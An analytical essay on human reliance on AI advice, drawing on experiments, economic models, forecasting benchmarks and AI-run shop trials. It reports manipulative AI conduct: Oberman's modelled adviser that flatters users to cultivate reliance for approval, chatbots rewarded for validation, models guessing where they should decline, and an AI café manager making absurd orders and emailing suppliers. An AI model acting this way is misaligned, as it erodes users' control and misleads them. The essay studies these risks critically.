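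An AI's mistake is probably harder to catch if the user would have made it too. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, asked language models to forecast short-term returns on shares. The forecasts relied too much on recent trends continuing, much as people's forecasts tend to, and the ranges given for possible returns were too narrow. An investor who already expects a share to keep rising would see nothing odd in such a forecast.

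Wharton Executive Education (2026) says Shaw and Nave's findings have significant implications for managers, but puzzles differ from a manager's decisions in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Errors may be harder to catch at work, because a buyer cannot check next month's demand for scarves the way anyone can check the price of the scarf in a few seconds. On the other hand, the puzzles had unusually tempting wrong answers, and participants had less to lose than a buyer who keeps ordering the wrong stock.

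### Errors people see and errors they must look for

Automation bias and algorithm aversion may occur in the same person at different moments. In experiments on algorithm aversion, people learn that the algorithm was wrong. The students in Skitka's study had to discover the errors by checking a gauge while they were busy with the joystick. People seem to react strongly to errors they know about and to miss many that they would have to look for.

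Buyers who respond only to errors they can see would correct a surplus of umbrellas and leave the shortage of soup alone.

If this explanation is right, feedback should help people catch more errors. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after every question whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had not simply become more suspicious.

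| Share of puzzles answered correctly | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

But much of the improvement in the table probably had little to do with the chatbot. People given rewards and feedback also did far better than the other group when neither had a chatbot, and someone who has worked out the right answer can easily reject a wrong one. A faulty chatbot lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points, compared with about 12 in the other group. The figures without a chatbot come from only one question per person, so the larger drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign that rewards and feedback reduced the harm. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

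In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, time pressure made people worse at replacing the chatbot's wrong answers with right ones, which was not the effect Shaw and Nave expected. Some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle, and their accuracy without the chatbot fell from 47% to 33%. They did not consult the chatbot more often or become clearly more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the three experiments combined, people corrected about 20% of the wrong answers they received, but only 6% under time pressure. A buyer with 14 seconds per product might sense that an order quantity is wrong and still replace it with one that is no better.

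### People who are better or worse than the system

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI did separately and together. It expressed the differences in standard deviations to make results from different tasks comparable. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

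Part of that loss may be a statistical effect, since the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have benefited from luck. The results also varied widely between experiments, and much of the variation depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Where people alone did better than the AI, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI alone did better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision, as a buyer does.

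In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with an AI, which was itself right 73% of the time. In the same study, people identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% of the time with an AI that was again right 73% of the time. If the errors of people and AI were independent, someone who always knew which to trust would have scored about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. People working with the AI fell about 19 points short of that on the reviews, but only about 5 points short on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer.

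The same may be true of buyers. But AI has become much more capable since the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, so there are probably now more tasks on which people make its answers worse. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, concluded that people mostly cannot do the reviewing that such policies require, but the bird results suggest that some people can, in tasks they are good at.

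But greater skill does not guarantee a good result. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick describes an experiment in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked on a business problem that the researchers had chosen because the AI would get it wrong. Consultants without AI solved it 84% of the time, and those with AI only 60% to 70%. The AI was excellent at many other tasks, so the consultants had little reason to suspect that this one was beyond it. In Lange's terms, the problem lay outside the system's validated domain.

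Experience on the job could also lead people to reject good advice. In Dell'Acqua's study, the nearly perfect AI raised accuracy by 11 percentage points among experienced recruiters and by 17 among less experienced ones. The gap could be due to chance, but it would also fit with experienced recruiters trusting their own judgement too much.

### Showing how a forecast works

There is only poor evidence that people catch more errors when a system explains how it reached its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor a display of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. Shaw and Nave's chatbot explained every answer it gave about the puzzles, and people still followed most of the wrong ones. Shaw and Nave did not test a version without explanations, so the explanations may have helped a little or made matters worse.

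Feddersen tested explanations in a forecasting tool. He recruited people online who worked in management or sales, or hoped to, and asked each to review a program's forecasts of daily sales for three Walmart food products. After exclusions, 230 people remained. One group saw only the forecast, a second also saw the parts that made it up, and a third could also change each part. For Memorial Day in 2016, for example, the program started from a general level of 72 units, subtracted 28 for the time of year and 17 because it was a Monday, and added 43 for the holiday, to reach 70.

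People who saw only the forecast changed 86% of the forecasts. Those who also saw its parts changed 78%, and those who could adjust the parts changed 62%. On average, the errors in their final forecasts were 7%, 5% and 8% larger than the program's own, respectively, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. People who could adjust the parts sometimes made huge changes, because dragging the point for Monday on the weekly pattern changed every Monday in the forecast.

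Feddersen also asked people how well they understood the program. Those who had seen no explanation rated their understanding highest, and those who could adjust the parts rated it lowest. He suggests that the complicated version made people realise what they did not understand. If he is right, that version could help a company notice its dependence on a forecast, even if it doesn't make the forecast more accurate. It would also follow that a buyer who claims to understand a simple screen may know less than one who admits to being confused.

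The experiment was a hard test for explanations. Participants had no information about the products that the program lacked, so they usually did best by leaving its forecasts unchanged. They earned a bonus for improving a forecast and lost nothing for making one worse, which encouraged them to make changes. The version without explanations also took less time for the same pay and may have attracted more experienced online workers. For one product, the program's forecast was visibly too low, and participants did improve it.

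Asking people to explain their changes to a forecast may work better than explaining the forecast to them. Feddersen cites a 2000 study by Goodwin in which people who had to request a change explicitly or give a reason for it made fewer harmful changes and still made the useful ones. Amazon's similar rule may have discouraged buyers from making useful changes too, because of the pressure to automate. In a later experiment by Goodwin and colleagues, tighter restrictions on changes led people to make larger and more harmful ones.

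### An hour in the laboratory and years at work

Skitka's students spent a little over an hour on the flight task itself, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent about an hour on theirs. Shaw and Nave's participants answered seven puzzles, and Feddersen's reviewed three forecasts. An organisation that buys a system may use it for ten years, and the claim that organisations gradually lose de facto control is about what happens over that time.

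The experiments were short, so they had to include many errors to measure anything. The advice was wrong on 12% of events in the flight task, on 15% or 25% of applications for most recruiters who had AI, and on about half of the puzzles. A good ordering system might make a serious mistake on one order in a thousand. People who see so few errors may stop looking for them, in which case the experiments understate the problem. A buyer would also wait weeks to learn whether an order was right, if she ever found out, while participants in Shaw and Nave's feedback group found out at once.

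Shaw and Nave cite research suggesting that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI during endoscopies can become worse at diagnosis without it. An hour-long experiment cannot detect this loss of skill because participants still have the skills they arrived with.

But time could also help people. A buyer who has used a program for years may know that it always orders too little before Easter, which no student could learn in an afternoon. She also has colleagues to ask and a reputation to protect. McKinley and colleagues analysed the retailer's records of real forecasts, rather than a laboratory task, and found that people made smaller changes as the algorithm improved. This is a sensible response to better forecasts, but it could also leave people relying on the algorithm if its forecasts later got worse without anybody noticing. None of these experiments followed people through years of good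 advice to see whether they would catch the first bad order.

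## Mathematical models of growing reliance on an adviser

Researchers can calculate how reliance would grow over years if people and advice systems followed simple rules. In such models, sensible users may stop checking the advice even when the adviser is honest.

### When checking stops paying

Suppose a firm makes 1,000 decisions a year on a program's advice. A wrong recommendation costs $10,000. A check costs $50 and always finds the error. Checking costs more than it saves once fewer than 1 in 200 recommendations are wrong, because $10,000 divided by 200 is $50. If 1 in 250 is wrong, the firm expects four errors a year, which cost $40,000. Catching them would cost $50,000, so the firm does better to rely on the program completely.

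*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking, which can be brief or thorough, as a search for an error that may not be there. In the paper's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix, and 600 minutes to sort out if it gets through. A sensible user stops checking once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. While the error rate is above that threshold, better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate. If the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the user cuts checking from about 12 minutes per draft to less than one, and 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error.

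The firm also has to know the error rate, which it can learn only by checking. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 200, it would need 598 checks that found no errors, which would cost nearly $30,000. A program that is wrong once in 250 times would pass that test about 9% of the time. Many firms will presumably stop checking before they have that much evidence. Lijo tested the effect of misplaced trust by having one AI model check another's drafts, each with nine figures from company filings. When he told the checker that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer figures per draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts. It let none through when he told it the true rate. The experiment involved no people, so it does not show how a buyer would behave.

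### One assumption behind a thousand recommendations

So far we have assumed that the program's errors are unrelated. Suppose instead that all 1,000 recommendations share one assumption, such as a four-week delivery time, and that each year there is a 0.4% chance that this assumption is wrong, making every recommendation wrong. The expected loss is still $40,000 a year. With unrelated errors, the firm would lose more than $100,000 in fewer than one year in 300, but with the shared assumption it would lose $10 million in about one year in 250 and nothing in the other years.

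Checking every recommendation still costs $50,000, more than the expected loss of $40,000. But a single $5,000 check of the assumption is well worth the money if it reliably finds the fault, because it prevents the same expected loss. If a $10 million loss would bankrupt the firm, it should be willing to pay even more than $40,000 to remove the risk.

A few ordinary checks might also be enough. If the firm checked one recommendation a week, it would spend $2,600 a year and discover the failure after about 20 wrong decisions. This works only if the check does not use the same assumption as the recommendation. A buyer who recalculates a reorder point of 499 with the same four-week delivery time will get 499 again and miss the error.

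A long record of good advice is weak evidence that an assumption shared by all the recommendations is safe. There is a 96% chance that the assumption holds for ten years, in which case the firm sees 10,000 correct recommendations. The firm has then tested the assumption only ten times, once a year, and ten successes cannot rule out a failure rate of 25% a year. It would need about 750 years without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was 0.4% or lower. If it mistakenly treated the recommendations as 10,000 separate tests, it would be 95% confident after ten years that the adviser's error rate was below 1 in 3,000.

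Asking a second AI may not help much, because AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often gave the same wrong answer, especially when both were relatively accurate. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, the errors of two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than those of two weaker models from the same company.

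Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had three older models from different companies forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This figure overstates how much the models shared faulty assumptions, because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two models that both correctly gave a coin a 50% chance of landing heads would have identical errors. Still, a firm that gets the same answer from two models should not treat the answers as independent.

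Insurance could protect the firm from a $10 million loss, but probably not if many other firms rely on the same AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites a warning from the insurance broker Aon that insurers may be able to absorb one client's large loss but cannot easily price losses that hit many clients at once.

### When the checker does not bear the loss

The person who decides whether to check often bears only part of the cost of an error. Suppose a wrong order costs the firm $10,000 but costs the buyer the equivalent of $2,000, through a smaller bonus and an unpleasant meeting. If she alone bears the $50 of effort that each check takes, she will stop checking once errors fall below 1 in 40, while the firm would like her to continue until they fall below 1 in 200. When the program is wrong once in 100 times, each check she skips saves her $50 of effort and costs the firm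 $100 on average.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse this conflict of interests more generally. They show that even workers with no biases or false beliefs can delegate more and check less than their employer would like. A small difference in how well workers find errors, or in how good the AI is, can also separate those who check carefully from those who do not check at all. A manager who expects checking to decline slowly might therefore notice the drop too late.

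Paying the buyer for correct decisions becomes expensive as the program improves. At an error rate of 1 in 100, a check raises her chance of a correct decision by one percentage point, so a $50 check is worth her while only if the bonus is at least $5,000 per correct decision. Since nearly all decisions are correct anyway, the firm would pay about $5 million a year to prevent ten errors that cost it $100,000. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any scheme that pays only for accuracy, the payment needed to keep people checking grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. The paper proposes planting errors and paying people to catch them. If the firm planted errors in 5% of recommendations and paid $1,000 for each one caught, the average reward for a check would be $50 however good the program was.

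### Oberman's model of an adviser rewarded for approval

In all of these calculations, the adviser has no influence on how much people rely on it. An old proposal in AI safety makes a similar assumption. It would let a powerful AI answer questions but not act, on the grounds that people can always ignore its answers. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, objects that the AI's messages can change how often people ignore it.

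In Oberman's model, a person and an adviser interact over many rounds. In each round the person either does what the adviser recommends or does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to this equation:

next reliance = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here ε is current reliance, the share (from 0 to 1) of the person's actions that follow the advice. A share δ of that reliance fades each round, as it might if someone went back to finding their own way after a month without a navigation app. How strongly the adviser's latest message builds reliance is given by η. It multiplies 1 − ε, the share of actions that do not yet follow the advice, so the same message has less effect on someone who already follows most of it. If every message has the same η, reliance moves towards η/(η + δ). With η and δ both at 0.01, the person ends up following half of the advice. If reliance never fades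 (δ = 0), they end up following nearly all of it.

The adviser can either answer or cultivate. Answering means giving the most helpful reply, which builds no reliance (η = 0). Cultivating means sending an engaging or flattering message that is slightly less useful but builds reliance. The adviser's only reward is the person's approval. Someone who relies on the adviser second-guesses it less and rates it more highly, so approval includes a bonus of αε, where α is the approval that full reliance would add. Cultivating therefore reduces approval by c units in the current round but increases it slightly in every later round.

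Whether it pays depends on the discount factor γ, the weight that the adviser gives to approval in the next round compared with this one. At γ = 0.95, approval ten rounds ahead counts for about 60% of approval now. A higher γ means a more patient adviser. Oberman proves that the best policy is always to answer unless γ exceeds this threshold:

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

In his example, α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade, so δ = 0. The threshold for γ is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. The first cultivating message lowers approval by 0.1 immediately and raises it by 0.01 in every later round. At γ = 0.9, the later gains total 0.09 after discounting, so the adviser does better to answer. At γ = 0.95, they total 0.19, so it does better to cultivate.

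### Fifteen rounds and sixteen

The gains are smaller if the adviser's influence disappears at the end of a session. Suppose that reliance returns to zero after a fixed number of rounds, and γ is still 0.95. In a session of 15 rounds, a cultivating message in the first round pays off in the other 14:

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097

This is less than the cost of 0.1, so cultivation is never worthwhile. With 16 rounds, one more term brings the sum to about 0.102, which makes it worthwhile.

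The switch has little effect in a session of 16 rounds, in which the adviser cultivates once and reliance reaches only 1%. The table shows the results of Oberman's model for longer sessions, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Rounds in a session | Rounds in which the adviser cultivates | Reliance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 30 | 12 | 11% |
| 50 | 27 | 24% |
| 100 | 54 | 42% |
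| No limit | 64 | 47% |

The adviser cultivates reliance at the start, when it has the most time to benefit, and stops when another message would no longer bring a net benefit. An adviser that gives more weight to future benefits stops later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and no limit on session length, reliance reaches about 90%.

Oberman concludes that the dangerous capability is persistence rather than intelligence, but his own formula gives some reason to doubt this. If a more intelligent adviser built reliance five times as fast (η = 0.05), cultivation would be worthwhile in sessions as short as four rounds.

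### Launch checks, caps and resets

Oberman shows why a developer can't conclude that an adviser will do little harm just because people ignore it in a test before launch. In every round, a message can change what a person does only to the extent that they follow advice, whatever the adviser does. If reliance is 1%, no message can shift their behaviour by more than 1%. But after 64 messages that cultivate reliance, it is 47%, and a single message can do far more. The launch test measures reliance before the adviser has changed it, much as a shop might test a forecast on sales from before the forecast affected its orders.

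Oberman measures a person's power by the result they can be sure of getting, whatever the adviser recommends. In his example, a person acting alone always picks a difficult but worthwhile task, worth 1 per round, and the adviser always steers them towards an easy one worth nothing. At 47% reliance, they can be sure of only 0.53 per round on average. That figure would be the same if the adviser instead recommended the worthwhile task every time, because it could stop doing so. On this measure, someone who relies on a good adviser has lost power even if they have lost nothing else so far.

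An outside cap would hold reliance below a fixed level whatever happened in the conversations. For example, a company might require staff to make 95% of decisions without advice. In Oberman's example, a 5% cap limits the loss to 5% of the value of each round. His general guarantee is much weaker, because in other situations one bad decision can do lasting damage. At γ = 0.95, a 5% cap guarantees nothing, since the maximum loss it allows equals everything the person could have gained. The adviser would also still have a reason to cultivate reliance up to the cap.

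In the example, a periodic memory reset removes the adviser's incentive to cultivate reliance if it returns reliance to zero every 15 rounds. But the reset does not limit reliance directly. Erasing the adviser's memory may not reduce the user's trust, so someone who followed 60% of the advice in one session may start the next at 60%. A strongly persuasive adviser could also build a lot of reliance within one session.

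Neither capping reliance nor resetting the adviser reverses the effects of advice already followed. A retailer that sold its warehouse on an adviser's recommendation, for example, will still have no warehouse. Oberman illustrates this with a model that has a good state and an inescapable bad state. If reliance is capped at 5% and the adviser always recommends the bad state, the person has a 5% chance of entering it each round and a 92% chance of having entered it after 50 rounds. Resets only slow this down, because reliance builds up again in each session. A cap also blocks good advice along with bad, and a reset erases things the user may want the adviser to remember.

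### How far the model applies

Oberman's adviser pursues approval over many rounds, and it is unclear how many real systems do. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, developers commonly train chatbots on people's judgements of which reply is better within a single session, which favours replies that please the user immediately. By contrast, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a deployed Pinterest recommendation system that was trained partly to keep users engaged and returning over the long term. This system is closer to Oberman's adviser, although it recommends images and products rather than decisions.

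Short-sighted training is reassuring only under Oberman's assumption that cultivation always reduces approval in the current round. *Position* also argues, however, that people reward agreement and validation immediately. If flattery builds reliance without reducing approval, c and the patience threshold are both zero. Cultivation would then benefit the adviser in any session of two or more rounds, and resetting the adviser every 15 rounds would not remove the incentive. Oberman's assumption may well be wrong for chatbots, and the result about 15 and 16 rounds depends on it.

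The model also simplifies the user, who either obeys or ignores each message. The user cannot use the advice to make their own plan, as a driver does who guesses from a strange detour that there is traffic ahead. Bad advice doesn't reduce the user's reliance either, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence on algorithm aversion. Oberman chose these simplifications to find guarantees that hold in the worst case, but they prevent the model from predicting how fast a typical user's reliance would grow. The numbers in his example are not estimates from data. He also leaves out changes in what the user wants and any loss of skill.

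### Reliance without a bad incentive

The firm with 1,000 decisions came to rely on its program for a different reason from the user in Oberman's model. The firm's program did not act to win approval or encourage reliance. The firm stopped checking because checks cost more than they saved, and a memory reset would not change those costs. Checking the assumptions behind the advice was very good value for the firm, but it might find nothing wrong in Oberman's model, because a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the user would have done anyway.

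Developers have no obvious reason to optimize ordering software for approval, so the cost calculation seems the better guide to stock ordering. Oberman's model is more relevant to a chatbot whose developer trains it on users' ratings.

Other models show further ways reliance can grow without a bad incentive. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 users who can work alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. In runs where users became more willing to accept answers unchecked after seeing others do so, a measure of how much they accepted wrong answers rose from about 0.3 to 0.5. Making verification visible to other users reversed the effect. Letting users verify answers is more realistic than letting them only obey or ignore advice, but these figures also come from a simulation rather than observed behaviour.

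Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, add the loss of skill. In their model, people delegate more when the AI outperforms them, and their skill improves with practice and declines with delegation. In the two stable outcomes, people either become highly skilled and stop delegating, or delegate everything and lose their skill. Two people who start with almost the same skill can end up at opposite extremes. Better AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely, and a person's results may improve for some time before falling below what practice alone would have achieved.

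That last result depends on Huang and Vishnoi's optimistic assumption that someone who keeps working alone will eventually become perfect at the task, and so outperform an imperfect AI. But no amount of practice would enable a buyer to forecast 20,000 items by Monday. For her, the loss of skill matters mainly if the software fails or she wants to judge its proposals.

Lost skill also makes reliance harder to reverse. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) treats it as a switching cost that grows the longer people use AI. In its model, a population that relies on AI goes back to working without it only if a lone person who stops can regain enough skill before giving up and returning to the AI. This depends on how quickly people relearn, not on how quickly they forgot. Oberman acknowledges that neither a cap nor a reset would restore lost skill. A buyer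 whose reliance was reset to zero overnight would still have to place the next morning's orders with her remaining skill.

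## How people and firms now use general-purpose AI for advice and ordering

Whether a firm should stop checking advice depends partly on how good the advice is. The ordering programs described so far do one narrow job, but people now ask general-purpose AI about suppliers, contracts and their marriages. AI has recently caught up with very good human forecasters at predicting whether public events will happen.

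### AI and professional forecasters

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest in which people and machines forecast many kinds of events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that it was the first time an AI had won.

Luck helps decide who wins a contest with many entrants, so comparing teams is more informative. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

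Despite the statistical tie, one team could still be better than the other. The size of the gap and its p-value imply a standard error of about 3 points, so the true lead could be around 6 points in either direction, but a 20-point lead for the professionals is no longer plausible. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The choice of bots also mattered a lot, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

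ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accuracy. In July 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives the scores as 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI, 62.8 for an ordinary person and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning. Giving every event a 50% chance would score 50, and being certain and right every time would score 100. A forecaster who gave a 68.9% chance to each of a series of events that all then happened would score 68.9, so even the best forecasters are far from perfect.

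The company Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters' results date from July 2024, when they worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but it is right that the AI systems have been answering different questions. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions and admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Wilson's comparison avoids this problem because the professionals and the bots forecast in the same season.

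The ordinary chatbots a manager might consult, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are about six months behind the top forecasting systems, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Those top systems are usually specialised ones built by forecasting start-ups. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot combining Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news search came 33rd of the 54 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions in the spring 2026 cup, which is below the middle. It also came 33rd among all 1,130 entrants, but most of them answered only some of the questions.

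Alexander also lists as an open question whether AI is equally good at conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. A shop's buyer usually needs a conditional forecast, for example how many cartons of soup would sell if she ordered 140. If the shop has always ordered 60, it has no record of what happens with a larger order. Metaculus, by contrast, can score its entrants because everyone eventually learns whether an event happened.

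Harford raises another problem with handing forecasts to AI, which is that people no longer learn from making them. The pharmaceutical company that Fildes and Goodwin studied spent 80 hours a month on review meetings. These may have been less wasteful than they look, because managers may also have used them to learn what assumptions were behind the forecasts. A company that replaced the meetings with a better forecast could keep its shelves better stocked but end up with fewer people who know how long its suppliers take to deliver.

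### Models that guess

A user who cannot check a model's answers needs it to decline to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The firm calculates the percentage of questions not answered correctly for which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In November 2026 the figure was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. In October it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

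A model can answer many questions correctly and still guess often on the rest. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second for the share of these questions it answers correctly. Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions without guessing. If the first guesses on 59% of the remaining 40 and the second on 4%, a user gets about 24 guesses from the first and 2 from the second.

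| | Guesses on 59% | Guesses on 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | about 24 | about 2 |
| "I don't know" | about 16 | about 38 |
| Share of answers given that are wrong | 28% | 3% |

Even if the first model knew 70 of the answers, a fifth of those it gave would be wrong. The firm in the earlier example, which pays $50 for a check and loses $10,000 from an error, should check both models' answers, since even an error rate of 3% is well above its threshold of 1 in 200. But suppose a shopkeeper asks which import rules apply to Turkish honey and can't check the reply. She can act on most of the second model's answers and call a lawyer about the rest, whereas more than a quarter of the first model's answers are wrong and she can't tell which.

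The test is deliberately hard, so error rates on everyday questions are probably much lower. It also covers facts, while much business advice concerns what to do. But the results are relevant to Lange's rule that a user should stop deferring to a system when a question lies outside its validated domain. Users can recognize such questions more easily when a model declines to answer than when it guesses.

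### What people hand over to Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines what people do with AI advice, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic.

To protect users' privacy, Sharma and colleagues had AI models read the conversations. A small model first discarded those with little relevance, including purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, was handing over moral judgements, or was handing over decisions or actions that ought to reflect their own values. The researchers call these risks "disempowerment potential" because they could seldom tell from a transcript what the user went on to do.

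Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds appeared in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software development. In one pattern, users asked Claude to write their romantic messages, sent them with little or no change and came back for more. Some later regretted it and told Claude "it wasn't me".

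These rates are rough. On a test set, Claude's ratings were within one level of a person's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe cases. False alarms also matter because severe cases are so rare. If Claude had wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. Some severe cases were probably missed too, since the first model missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

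Many people could also rely on Claude despite the low rates, because the rating scheme treats help with technical or low-stakes tasks as harmless. If a shopkeeper let Claude set every order without checking any, her conversations would probably count as "none", or the small model would discard them. The scheme also doesn't count losing a skill as harmful unless a person needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. Sharma and colleagues compare the harmless kind of loss to forgetting how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS. Their study measures something more personal than a buyer's reliance on a forecast, and one could easily rise while the other falls.

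One of their findings does bear on Oberman's model, in which an adviser encourages reliance to win approval. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average only where users showed signs of having acted against their values, often with regret. Oberman assumed that encouraging reliance lowers approval of the adviser somewhat at first, but these ratings suggest that it may not.

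However, the ratings being compared come from different conversations. Someone who asks Claude to confirm that their ex is a narcissist may be more inclined to press a thumbs-up button than someone with a broken spreadsheet, whatever the reply. Sharma and colleagues could not observe how the same person would have rated a more independent answer. They also tested a preference model, a program developers use in training to predict which replies people will like. Choosing replies by its scores did not much change the share of disempowering ones. The incentive in Oberman's model may therefore be weaker in training than it looks from the raw ratings.

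Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The increase may reflect the new versions of Claude released by then, more vulnerable people leaving ratings, or users becoming more willing to confide in Claude. The data cannot separate these explanations.

### Shops run by AI

A few shops have let a general-purpose model make the stock decisions. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the products, set the prices and decided when to restock, and people filled the fridge. According to Anthropic, it kept track of the stock and reordered when it ran low, as a reorder point would. Its decisions about money were much worse, and the shop made a loss. It sold metal cubes for less than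 it had paid for them and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It also charged $3 for a Coke Zero that staff could get free from the fridge next to it.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did better in the second phase. With Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 in charge, weeks in which the shop lost money became rare. Anthropic had also changed the procedures, so that Claude could always see what it had paid for an item and had to research prices and delivery times before making a quote. Anthropic thinks these procedures were among the most effective changes. Its employees had also grown tired of talking Claude into discounts. The newer models probably account for some of the improvement, but the experiment cannot show how much.

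Anthropic also added a second AI as chief executive to impose some discipline. The chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic says it shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same model, which limits the usefulness of asking a second AI for a second opinion. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both AIs responded enthusiastically. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

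Claude could not pay suppliers, so a person had to approve each purchase. Anthropic does not report how often that person refused one. If they never did, their approval may have been as much a formality as that of the buyer who signs every proposed order.

Andon Labs later opened businesses of its own. At its shop in San Francisco, an AI called Luna chooses the products and sets the prices. *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) describes its purchases. At the company's café in Stockholm, an AI called Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of a "Hall of Shame", a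 shelf where the baristas displayed such purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves. Willison objects that the experiment wasted the time of people who had not agreed to take part, such as suppliers who received emails headed "EMERGENCY" when Mona tried to cancel an order.

The staff easily noticed mistakes like the 120 eggs, because the eggs were on the counter and the café had no stove. If Mona ordered too few cinnamon buns, though, they would sell out, like the soup, and the staff might not recognize the mistake. The anecdotes are therefore good evidence that an AI manager can make absurd purchases, but not of how well it judges ordinary quantities.

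The models in Project Vend are already well behind the best available, and better models will presumably make fewer absurd purchases. This should save money, but after a year of orders that looked sensible, the baristas would have less reason to read the next one carefully, even if Mona had been ordering too few buns all along.

### An outdated wiki at Amazon

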